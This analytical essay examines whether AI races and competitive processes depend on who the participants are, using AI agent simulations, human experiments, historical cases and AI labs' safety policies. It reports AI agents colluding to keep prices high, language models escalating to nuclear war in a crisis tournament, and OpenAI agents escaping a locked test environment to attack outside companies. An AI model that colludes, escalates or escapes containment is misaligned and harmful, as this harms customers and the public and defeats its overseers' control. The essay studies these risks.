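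The 54% figure describes models from early 2024 and is a poor guide to current ones. Researchers have since used such simulations to study institutions as well as models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is about self-governance in GovSim and cites studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among AI agents. These studies are useful for understanding RAAPs because a new institution changes every agent's incentives at once. *Cooperate or Collapse* had already found that letting the agents talk to each other was key to their success.

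*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 kinds of simulation, several of which involve competition over resources. In one, agents queue for computing time on cheap processors and can pay a fee to guarantee a place. Two agents sometimes help each other to the front while the rest wait. In another, AI sellers with no explicit way to coordinate sometimes come to keep their prices high. Telling the agents to behave fairly or not to collude was often not enough when nothing in the simulation enforced it.

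That last result fits Critch's view that people should change the mechanism instead of relying on the participants' good intentions. But the high prices complicate his story, because these sellers arrive at a profitable arrangement without discussing it, and their customers pay for it, whereas the company boards in the Production Web can't agree to slow down. AI systems that cooperate well with each other could therefore escape a race to the bottom and still treat outsiders badly, and in the Production Web most people eventually become outsiders.

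Huang and colleagues keep the agents' roles, instructions and objectives fixed while they change structural features such as incentives or who can talk to whom. This is a good way to measure the structure's effects. To learn whether the outcome is agent-agnostic, they would also need to compare how different kinds of agents behave in the same structure.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports a tournament that varies both the players and the situation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.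 Occasionally, an accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |

Some outcomes of these crises were agent-agnostic. At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game, and both did in 95% of them. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Other outcomes depended on which models were playing. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted the maximum of 40.

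The situation also affected the models differently. GPT-5.2 appeared the most peaceful of the three in games without a deadline, where it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time, but it used them in every game with a deadline. Claude escalated to about the same high level in both. The effect of the deadlines themselves is uncertain, because each belonged to a particular scenario whose other features may also have mattered. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a model by its behavior in one setting.

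The tournament also produced something like Critch's Flash War. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a drastic but lesser step, and an accident turned it into all-out war. The accidents would have done much less harm if the two sides had not already been so close to all-out war.

The models may have refused to make concessions because of the game's incentives or because of their training. Companies train their language models on similar text with similar methods, so a replacement model may be too similar to the original to show which explanation is right. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

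A comparison with people would be more informative. Payne mentions an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If that result generalizes, a Flash War may be less likely with officers like Petrov in charge than with machines.

### People in an AI race

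*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses data from 338 people, who each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of money, worth £2. But the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to suffer a setback and lose everything.

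The experimenters varied the maximum chance of a setback, which applied to a winner who had been unsafe in every round. They expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both cases. The experimenters later added a version with a maximum of 10%, in which players chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the players ignored their incentives. Consider a nine-round game against a rival who is always safe. A player who is also always safe ties for first place and earns 59 units. A player who chooses unsafe development just once wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, unless there is a setback. Since only one round in nine was unsafe, the chance of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum $m$. The player's expected earnings are therefore

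$$110.4 \times \left(1 - \frac{m}{9}\right)$$

That is about 109 units if the maximum is 10%, 103 if it is 60%, and 99 if it is 90%. All three are far better than 59. Raising the maximum risk hardly changed the reward for cutting a corner once, which may help explain why it had so little effect.

The players' measured willingness to gamble didn't predict who would choose unsafe development, and neither did age, sex or nationality. The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This looks like a control loop in which one player's recklessness encourages the other's, though the same habit could also help two careful players stay careful. The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn against treating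 the result as proof of cause and effect.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both sides had just been safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. But among players who had just been unsafe, those who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again.

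Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. Unsafe development earned more in each round whatever the rival did, so some players might have chosen it even without a rival.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a much richer game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and can negotiate, spy on each other, regulate or go to war. Three facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 and then compared what they remembered. Companies generally raced, and often neglected safety internally while emphasising it to governments. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and losing blocs often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to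 reach without government intervention, and players often deceived each other even after signing one.

The race appeared in most games even though different people filled the roles, so the series is an informal swap test. The race also resembled a RAAP in persisting through other changes. In early games, adding teams that could neither build advanced AI nor govern those who did made little difference to the outcome. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed progress but didn't stop it.

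But the designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted, so a race among the companies is partly a result of the rules. Many of the players came from the same circles, and all five conference games were held at events of the Effective Altruism community, whose members tend to worry about AI. The facilitators had helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

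Some results did depend on who was in charge. A change of American president could disrupt AI policy, and the games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the development of AI is not bound to follow any particular path.

### Changing the incentives and the players together

A direct test of Critch's concept would test several kinds of agents under each of several incentive structures. For example, researchers could run the race with safe and unsafe development in three versions: without a rival, with a rival who shares the prize equally, and with a rival when the winner takes everything. People and AI models would play all three versions. In those with a rival, people would play against other people, and each model would play against copies of itself. One of the models could be trained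 to avoid unsafe choices even if it lost.

The following results are invented. They give the percentage of rounds in which each kind of agent chooses unsafe development.

| Incentives (invented data) | People | Model A | Model B | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 15 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Rival, shared prize | 25 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Rival, winner takes all | 80 | 70 | 75 | 10 |

A standard way to measure the total variation in such a table is to take the difference between each number and the overall average, square it, and add up the squares. Statisticians can then divide the total into three parts:

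$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{incentives}} + V_{\text{agents}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction arises because agents respond differently to the same change in incentives. Payne's tournament suggests that it can be large, since GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline than in games without one, while Claude did not.

Without the cautious model, the incentives explain 96% of the variation in the table, the agents 2.5% and the interaction between them 1.6%. This would be strong evidence that the outcome is agent-agnostic. With the cautious model included, the incentives explain only 54%, the agents 27% and the interaction 19%. How much the incentives matter therefore depends on which agents could realistically fill the roles. Researchers should choose the agents and the incentives before they see any results, because otherwise they could make incentives look powerful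 by comparing very similar agents.

Even a complete table would leave out part of Critch's argument. The cautious model resists the pressure, but in a real market it might lose its customers and disappear. To test this, researchers could make different kinds of agents race against each other and replace each loser with a copy of the winner. If all four kinds start out equally common and the winner takes everything, the average rate of unsafe development starts at about 59%. If the cautious model then keeps losing until no copies are left, while the others remain equally common and don't change their behaviour, the average rises to 75%, the same as if the cautious model had never taken part. If customers could see each company's safety record and preferred the cautious ones, the model might survive and bring the average down.

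Researchers could also disturb the race, for example by suspending the prize for ten rounds, and see whether unsafe development returns to its old level once they restore the prize.

### From a short game to a whole civilisation

Participants in the race experiment spent about 20 minutes on it and could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Large companies have much more to gain from winning, so the pressure on them may be much stronger. They also have more to lose and more time to think, and their managers can talk to rivals. A laboratory result could therefore overstate or understate the effect of competition on companies.

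Most of these games also have fixed rules. The players can't elect a government that bans unsafe development, and they can't refuse to play and start a different industry. Intelligence Rising does let governments act, but a team of two or three people can agree on a policy far more quickly than a real government, which has to deal with courts, voters and its own departments.

The later stages of the Production Web are even harder to reproduce. Experimenters can tell players that they depend on the companies to survive, but the players will know that they are in no real danger. Their response to a simulated oxygen shortage may therefore reveal little about what they would do in a real one.

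A process can also look very robust in a laboratory without being robust enough to threaten humanity's existence. Suppose that a race resumes after 95 out of 100 interruptions. Most experimenters would be impressed. But if a real race had the same chance of resuming, and something interrupted it once a year, the chance that it would still be running after 50 years would be

$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

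This assumes that the interruptions are independent, but they might not be. Each recovery could make the companies more powerful and the next interruption less likely to succeed, or people could learn from each failure how to stop the race permanently. A nine-round game is too short to show which would happen.

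## Historical cases: arms races, markets, aviation and the ozone layer

Nobody can rerun history with different people in charge, so applying the swap test to it means looking for times when new people took over the same roles, or when something interrupted a process and it either resumed or didn't. Five cases allow at least part of this: a naval race, a nuclear false alarm, a stock market crash, the safety record of airlines, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

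### The naval race before 1914

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany had been expanding its navy since 1898 and could now hope to catch up. The table shows how many battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind each government ordered in each year's programme. It leaves out ships that British dominions and colonies paid for.

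| Programme | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 |

Each side set its target by looking at the other. Britain imported much of its food and came to want 1.6 times as many of these ships as Germany. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, hoped for two-thirds of the British number. If Germany has 15 ships, Britain then wants 24, which makes Germany want 16, which makes Britain want nearly 26. In general, if Britain wants $b$ times the German fleet and Germany wants $g$ times the British one, the two targets are incompatible whenever

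$$b \times g > 1$$

Here the product is about 1.07, so neither government could reach its target without putting the other below its own.

The British side of the naval race passed a fairly good swap test, because the race continued after the people in charge changed. A Liberal government took office at the end of 1905 wanting to spend less on the navy, and by 1908 it had cut the yearly order to two ships. Germany ordered four that year. In 1909 the British public panicked over rumours that Germany was secretly building even faster. The Admiralty asked for six ships, ministers who wanted to economise offered four, and the government ordered eight. Winston Churchill was one of those ministers, but his policy changed with his role, much as Gilbert would expect. After he took charge of the navy in 1911, he fought for bigger naval budgets against the chancellor who had been his ally two years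 earlier.

Germany offers no such test, because Tirpitz held his post from 1897 to 1916 and Wilhelm II, who loved warships, was emperor throughout. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor from 1909, wanted a naval agreement but could not overrule them. The race may therefore have been agent-agnostic in Britain but much less so in Germany.

The naval race ended without a treaty. Talks in 1912 failed, partly because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. But Germany also had to face France and Russia on land, and from 1912 its army took priority. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept ten ships to Britain's sixteen, which brought the product of the two countries' targets down to exactly 1. When war began in August 1914, Britain had roughly 29 of these ships in service and Germany about 17. The race had badly damaged relations between the two countries, though the crisis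 that led to war began in the Balkans.

Arming can make war more attractive even when neither side misunderstands the other. In the model from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, a state that arms to deter its rival gains less from peace because it has to keep paying for the arms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 100 to a state before it pays for arms, and that attacking is worth 75 on average, allowing for the chance of defeat and for the savings if it wins and can disarm. If arms cost 10, peace is worth 90 and the state prefers it. If they cost 30, peace is worth only 70 and the state prefers to attack, so its rival needs still more weapons to deter it.

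### Rivalry and how states treat their people

Over centuries, the same kind of pressure may also have shaped states internally. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make this case in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). According to the summary by Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", so, they argue, a seemingly beneficial invention can leave people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage.

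Grain farming is a possible example, since it fed more people but also gave rulers a crop they could easily count, store and tax. Mass armies were better for ordinary people. A government that needed millions of willing soldiers and munitions workers had a reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read, and several countries extended the vote during the First World War or soon after it. The pressure was similar in both cases, but whether it helped ordinary people depended on what rulers needed from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

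In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes the control loop, in which a group that gains an advantage eventually forces the others to adopt it or lose their resources. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) gives an example. Sovereign territorial states standardised weights and measures, which helped their economies and so their capacity to wage war, giving them an edge over other forms of political organisation. Japan adapted quickly to this kind of pressure. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and from 1868 a new government built a modern army and industry. China faced similar pressure but changed much more slowly, and it lost a war to Japan in 1895. It suffered heavily but survived, so even a slow state had several decades to respond.

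*Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, as one would expect if competition drives adoption. The effect on people is less uniform. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure after 1945 by moving public spending towards social programmes, while autocracies with strong allies took as much wealth from their people as they could. If so, the spread of technology is closer to agent-agnostic than the way states treat their people.

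An effective state is also not necessarily a good one. Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* suggests that war in Europe tended to reward better-run states, and that this might make up for some of the damage, which included ruined cities and the death at 32 of the astronomer who invented the telescopic sight. But a state that collects taxes efficiently can spend them on another invasion as well as on schools.

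### One officer in 1983

Nuclear deterrence outlasted every leader of the Cold War, but on the night of 26 September 1983 it may have depended on one man. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Soviet satellites appeared to detect an American missile, and then four more. He reported a false alarm because he thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

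Petrov had trained as an engineer. Many years later, he said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that he thought another officer would have passed on the alarm as real. If he was right, the outcome would have failed the swap test. This is only one man's opinion of his colleagues, but it is a good reason not to treat people in such positions as interchangeable.

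How much his judgement mattered also depends on what his superiors would have done, since Petrov could not launch anything himself. Suppose that half of the officers who might have been on duty would have passed on the alarm, and that the leadership would have retaliated in one such case out of twenty. The chance of war would then have been

$$0.5 \times 0.05 = 2.5\%$$

That is much lower than the popular version of the story implies, but the risk adds up over repeated alarms.

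Other false alarms occurred in 1979, when a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, in 1980, when a faulty computer chip did something similar, and in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket alarmed the Russians. Different people were on duty each time, and they always avoided war. This looks like a weak protective RAAP, in which a second sensor, a senior officer or a few minutes of doubt stops an error from spreading. It protects people only if the system includes those steps, and Critch's Flash War begins with two governments that have removed them or made them a formality.

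Deterrence never ended, but the two sides made it slower. Two months after Petrov's alarm, the United States began deploying missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. A 1987 treaty eliminated those missiles and their Soviet counterparts, and let each side's inspectors watch the other comply. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier, and it is hard to imagine his predecessors signing it. The treaty collapsed in 2019, so the extra time it provided was not permanent.

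### A crash that lasted minutes

Critch and Russell's example of trading algorithms that wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market shows a loop running faster than any officer could act. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported on their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

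They concluded that a single large order triggered the crash. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

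A rough model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let $v_t$ be the number of contracts traded in minute $t$, and $b$ the number that people would have traded anyway. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells leads to $k$ trades in total, as it passes from hand to hand. Then

$$v_{t+1} = b + 0.09\,k\,v_t$$

Volume levels off at about 1.8 times normal if $k$ is 5, but if $k$ is 12, it keeps growing until the algorithm has nothing left to sell or something interrupts it.

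Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he points out that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce. Once prices fell in one market, traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to others within minutes.

In 2015, however, American prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But he had done the same on many other days when the market didn't crash. Without him or without the large seller, that afternoon might have gone differently, so the crash of 6 May probably fails the swap test. The tendency of fast markets to run out of buyers is more robust. On 24 August 2015, with different sellers and different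 news, exchanges had to halt trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times.

The Chicago exchange's computers broke the loop by automatically pausing trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to rise. The SEC and the exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes, and later replaced them with limits on how far a price can move at once. They also tightened the rules for the whole market, which now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020.

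A trader who stops alone while prices are falling may miss his chance to sell, but he loses nothing to his rivals if everyone has to stop. The halts work well because every trade has to go through an exchange that can refuse it. In the Production Web, companies trade in digital currencies outside the banks, and there may be no comparable way to halt trading. Unlike a missile launch, a fall in share prices can also be reversed, sometimes within twenty minutes.

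### Why airlines did not race to the bottom

Airlines compete fiercely on price, and an airline that skimped on maintenance would save money long before it had an accident. Yet the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Competition increased sharply after 1978, when the United States stopped setting fares and routes. Over the following decades, Pan Am, Eastern and TWA went out of business and the industry's staff changed almost completely, but safety standards stayed high and flying kept getting safer.

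Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation, which Gupta (2020) summarises in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, likewise finds that competition did not simply drive safety down. The industry adopted AI cautiously, starting with uses that were not critical to safety.

Part of the explanation is a control loop that acts on small errors. According to the University of North Dakota, anyone who works in the system can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts pool the reports to look for patterns that might lead to an accident. A report from a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can therefore help rival airlines avoid the same mistake without harming the pilot's own airline. Airlines also share an interest in safety, because a crash frightens every airline's passengers and the same regulator can ground any of them.

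These protections can fail. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and gave it software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before governments grounded the plane. Safety data can also go unused. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of more than 15,000 cases in about three years of helicopters and airliners coming too close to each other near Reagan National Airport.

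Each plane crash left most of humanity unharmed, so people could learn from it and make flying safer. If a process ended humanity, nobody would be left to learn from it, but people could still learn from smaller, earlier accidents if they reported them and somebody acted on the reports.

### One rule for every producer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and safe to handle, and companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Worldwide production fell for a while, then rose again as other uses grew. A producer that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost customers to those that continued, so production recovered from the partial ban, much as one would expect of a RAAP.

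The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed the incentives for all producers together. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. It took effect only once countries that used two-thirds of the world's supply had ratified it, and it restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 3 a year by staying outside and making CFCs, but loses $10f$ in trade, where $f$ is the share of its trading partners that have joined. Joining pays if

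$$10f > 3$$

The country does better to join only if more than 30% of its partners have joined, and its joining then adds to the pressure on countries still outside the treaty. The trade rule turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the two-thirds requirement meant early members did not have to take the risk alone. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. The company had reason to expect it could sell the substitutes, and a worldwide rule would hurt it less than an American one that didn't bind its foreign rivals.

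The treaty has since withstood a period of illegal production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although all production should have ended in 2010. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell back quickly after the Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production. New factory owners had responded to the old incentive, but monitoring stations could detect the gas wherever it came from, and the phase-out of CFCs resumed.

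### Races that leave no historians

All five cases left survivors who could describe them. If an arms race had caused human extinction, nobody would be here to record it, so the fact that no recorded arms race has done so is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

How much weaker is controversial. Suppose you think it equally likely that the Cold War carried a 1% risk of extinction or a 50% risk. If you treat survival as ordinary evidence, the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis falls to

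$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 34\%$$

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example favours counting survival as evidence, even though you were bound to observe it whichever hypothesis was true. A prisoner who finds that every marksman has missed could not have observed anything else, yet he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Anyone who still doesn't count survival as evidence should stay at 50%, but even 34% is hardly reassuring.

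Selection also distorts the historical record. Suppose 50 civilisations face a crisis with a 10% chance of extinction and another 50 face one with a 90% chance. On average, 45 of the first group and 5 of the second survive, so nine in ten surviving civilisations will have faced the milder crisis. Even a careful count of near misses would therefore make crises in general look safer than they are.

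Relying on famous cases can also mislead. The naval race is famous partly because a world war followed, and the ozone treaty partly because it succeeded. Few people have heard of the naval race between Argentina and Chile, which the two countries ended by agreement in 1902. Studying only famous cases could therefore make races seem more likely to end in war, and treaties more likely to succeed, than they are. It would be better to define a race first, for example as two rivals that both raise military spending by half within five years, and then find every case that fits.

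### When people could stop the process

The trading halts and the ozone treaty worked without making anyone less greedy. Each applied to nearly all participants at once, so complying didn't put anyone at a disadvantage, and someone could detect cheating. Britain's naval cuts before 1909 didn't bind Germany, which kept building, and the race resumed with a larger British order for ships than before.

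What people have to give up also matters. Families could keep their refrigerators after the ozone treaty because chemists found other gases to put in them. Governments signed a similar agreement on climate change in 1992, and since then carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60%. Substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive for decades, and the fossil fuel industry was already entrenched, as Critch and Russell describe. A common rule is therefore much easier to agree on before an economy depends on what the rule would restrict.

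Individuals still mattered at particular moments. Petrov may have prevented a war, and Gorbachev made possible a treaty that deterrence alone would not have produced. But the missiles stayed on alert after Petrov's decision, and another officer would have had to judge the next false alarm.

People in these cases never had to stop something that was already more powerful than they were. Exchanges could switch off the trading programs, and governments could close a CFC factory. The cases support the view that competitive processes can be stopped, often by ordinary means, while someone still has authority over everyone taking part. They provide no evidence about the last stage of the Production Web, where nobody has that authority.

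## Competitive pressure among AI developers and users, 2025 and 2026

AI developers are still racing each other. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added provisions about competition to their written safety rules, and their employees and leaders described feeling pressure to compete. Both companies also slowed down at times when no law required it, which suggests that the pressure has limits.

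### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company considers a model too dangerous to release. It covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. But if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it

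- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to support this claim.

Whether OpenAI could satisfy the condition about overall risk depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's model will already help anyone to make a known biological weapon. A terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses can then use the other one, so the refusal protects fewer people than before. The same reasoning doesn't work for a model that escapes its developer's control, because one company's escaped model doesn't make another's any less dangerous. If two companies' models each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

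$$1 - 0.98^2 \approx 4\%$$

On a strict reading, the clause therefore gives OpenAI some room to relax its safeguards against misuse but very little to relax those against losing control.

Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, since each would have to stay more careful than the other. A third company without such a rule would be a bigger problem. If the first two had safeguards worth 80 points on some scale and the third had safeguards worth 30, the rule would let the first two drop to 31. Only OpenAI's judgement about overall risk would then prevent it from dropping that far. Outsiders should at least be able to tell if OpenAI uses the clause, because it has to announce the change.

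Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on what rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so the prospect of competition was enough to change the policy.

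The new policy still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and they depend on the state of the race:

| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safety measures | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
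| Not clearly ahead | Strong at every rival with such a model | To match or exceed them, and to delay if it has to |
| Not clearly ahead | Weak at one or more rivals | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July revision, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is where competition is most dangerous.

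Anthropic could be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Suppose that a careful company adds $r_A$ to the yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless rival adds $r_B$, and that the careful company's research lowers the rival's risk by a fraction $d$. Staying in the race is safer than leaving it only if

$$d \times r_B > r_A$$

If the careful company adds 1% risk and the rival adds 5%, the research has to cut the rival's risk by more than a fifth. Nobody has measured this reduction, $d$, and it could be negative if the careful company makes its rivals hurry. The blogger thezvi raises this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race too.

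Within a year, two companies with different leaders had written rules that they can loosen in response to competition. This is some evidence that their position in the market matters more than who runs them. But they did not write their rules independently. OpenAI notes that parts of its framework parallel Anthropic's policy and that it drew on Meta's in choosing which dangers to track. If companies copy one another's rules, both weak and strong clauses could spread without any competitive pressure.

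### What people inside the companies say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI research could soon speed itself up so much that no one could control the results, and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing down. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI supported them as a company, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

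The letter largely fits Critch's description of a force that participants dislike but don't control. Pachocki has more influence over OpenAI's research than almost anyone, yet he signed a request for outside help. But the signatories are a self-selected group, and people who work at competing companies have a reason to blame competition for what they do. The letter would be better evidence if it named a decision that competition had forced on a company, such as skipping a safety test.

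In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. Two things had convinced him that safety research needed more time. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

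1. Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and made the rest depend on other companies and governments. One would expect this under competitive pressure, since evaluators slow a company down relatively little, whereas a limit on its pace could make it lose its lead.

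*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but if each of them would slow down once the others did, they are in an assurance game. The endorsements don't show which game they are in, because a lab can easily endorse a slowdown without slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists several obstacles to a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI had postponed its offering until at least the following year.

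Amodei also thinks that competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

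If this is true, it is a protective control loop that would operate regardless of who the applicants were. The evidence is one executive's account of his own company, and thezvi points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. The loop also depends on companies needing human researchers, so it would weaken as AI took over their work. The employees who signed the July letter would lose influence for the same reason.

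### The pauses of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

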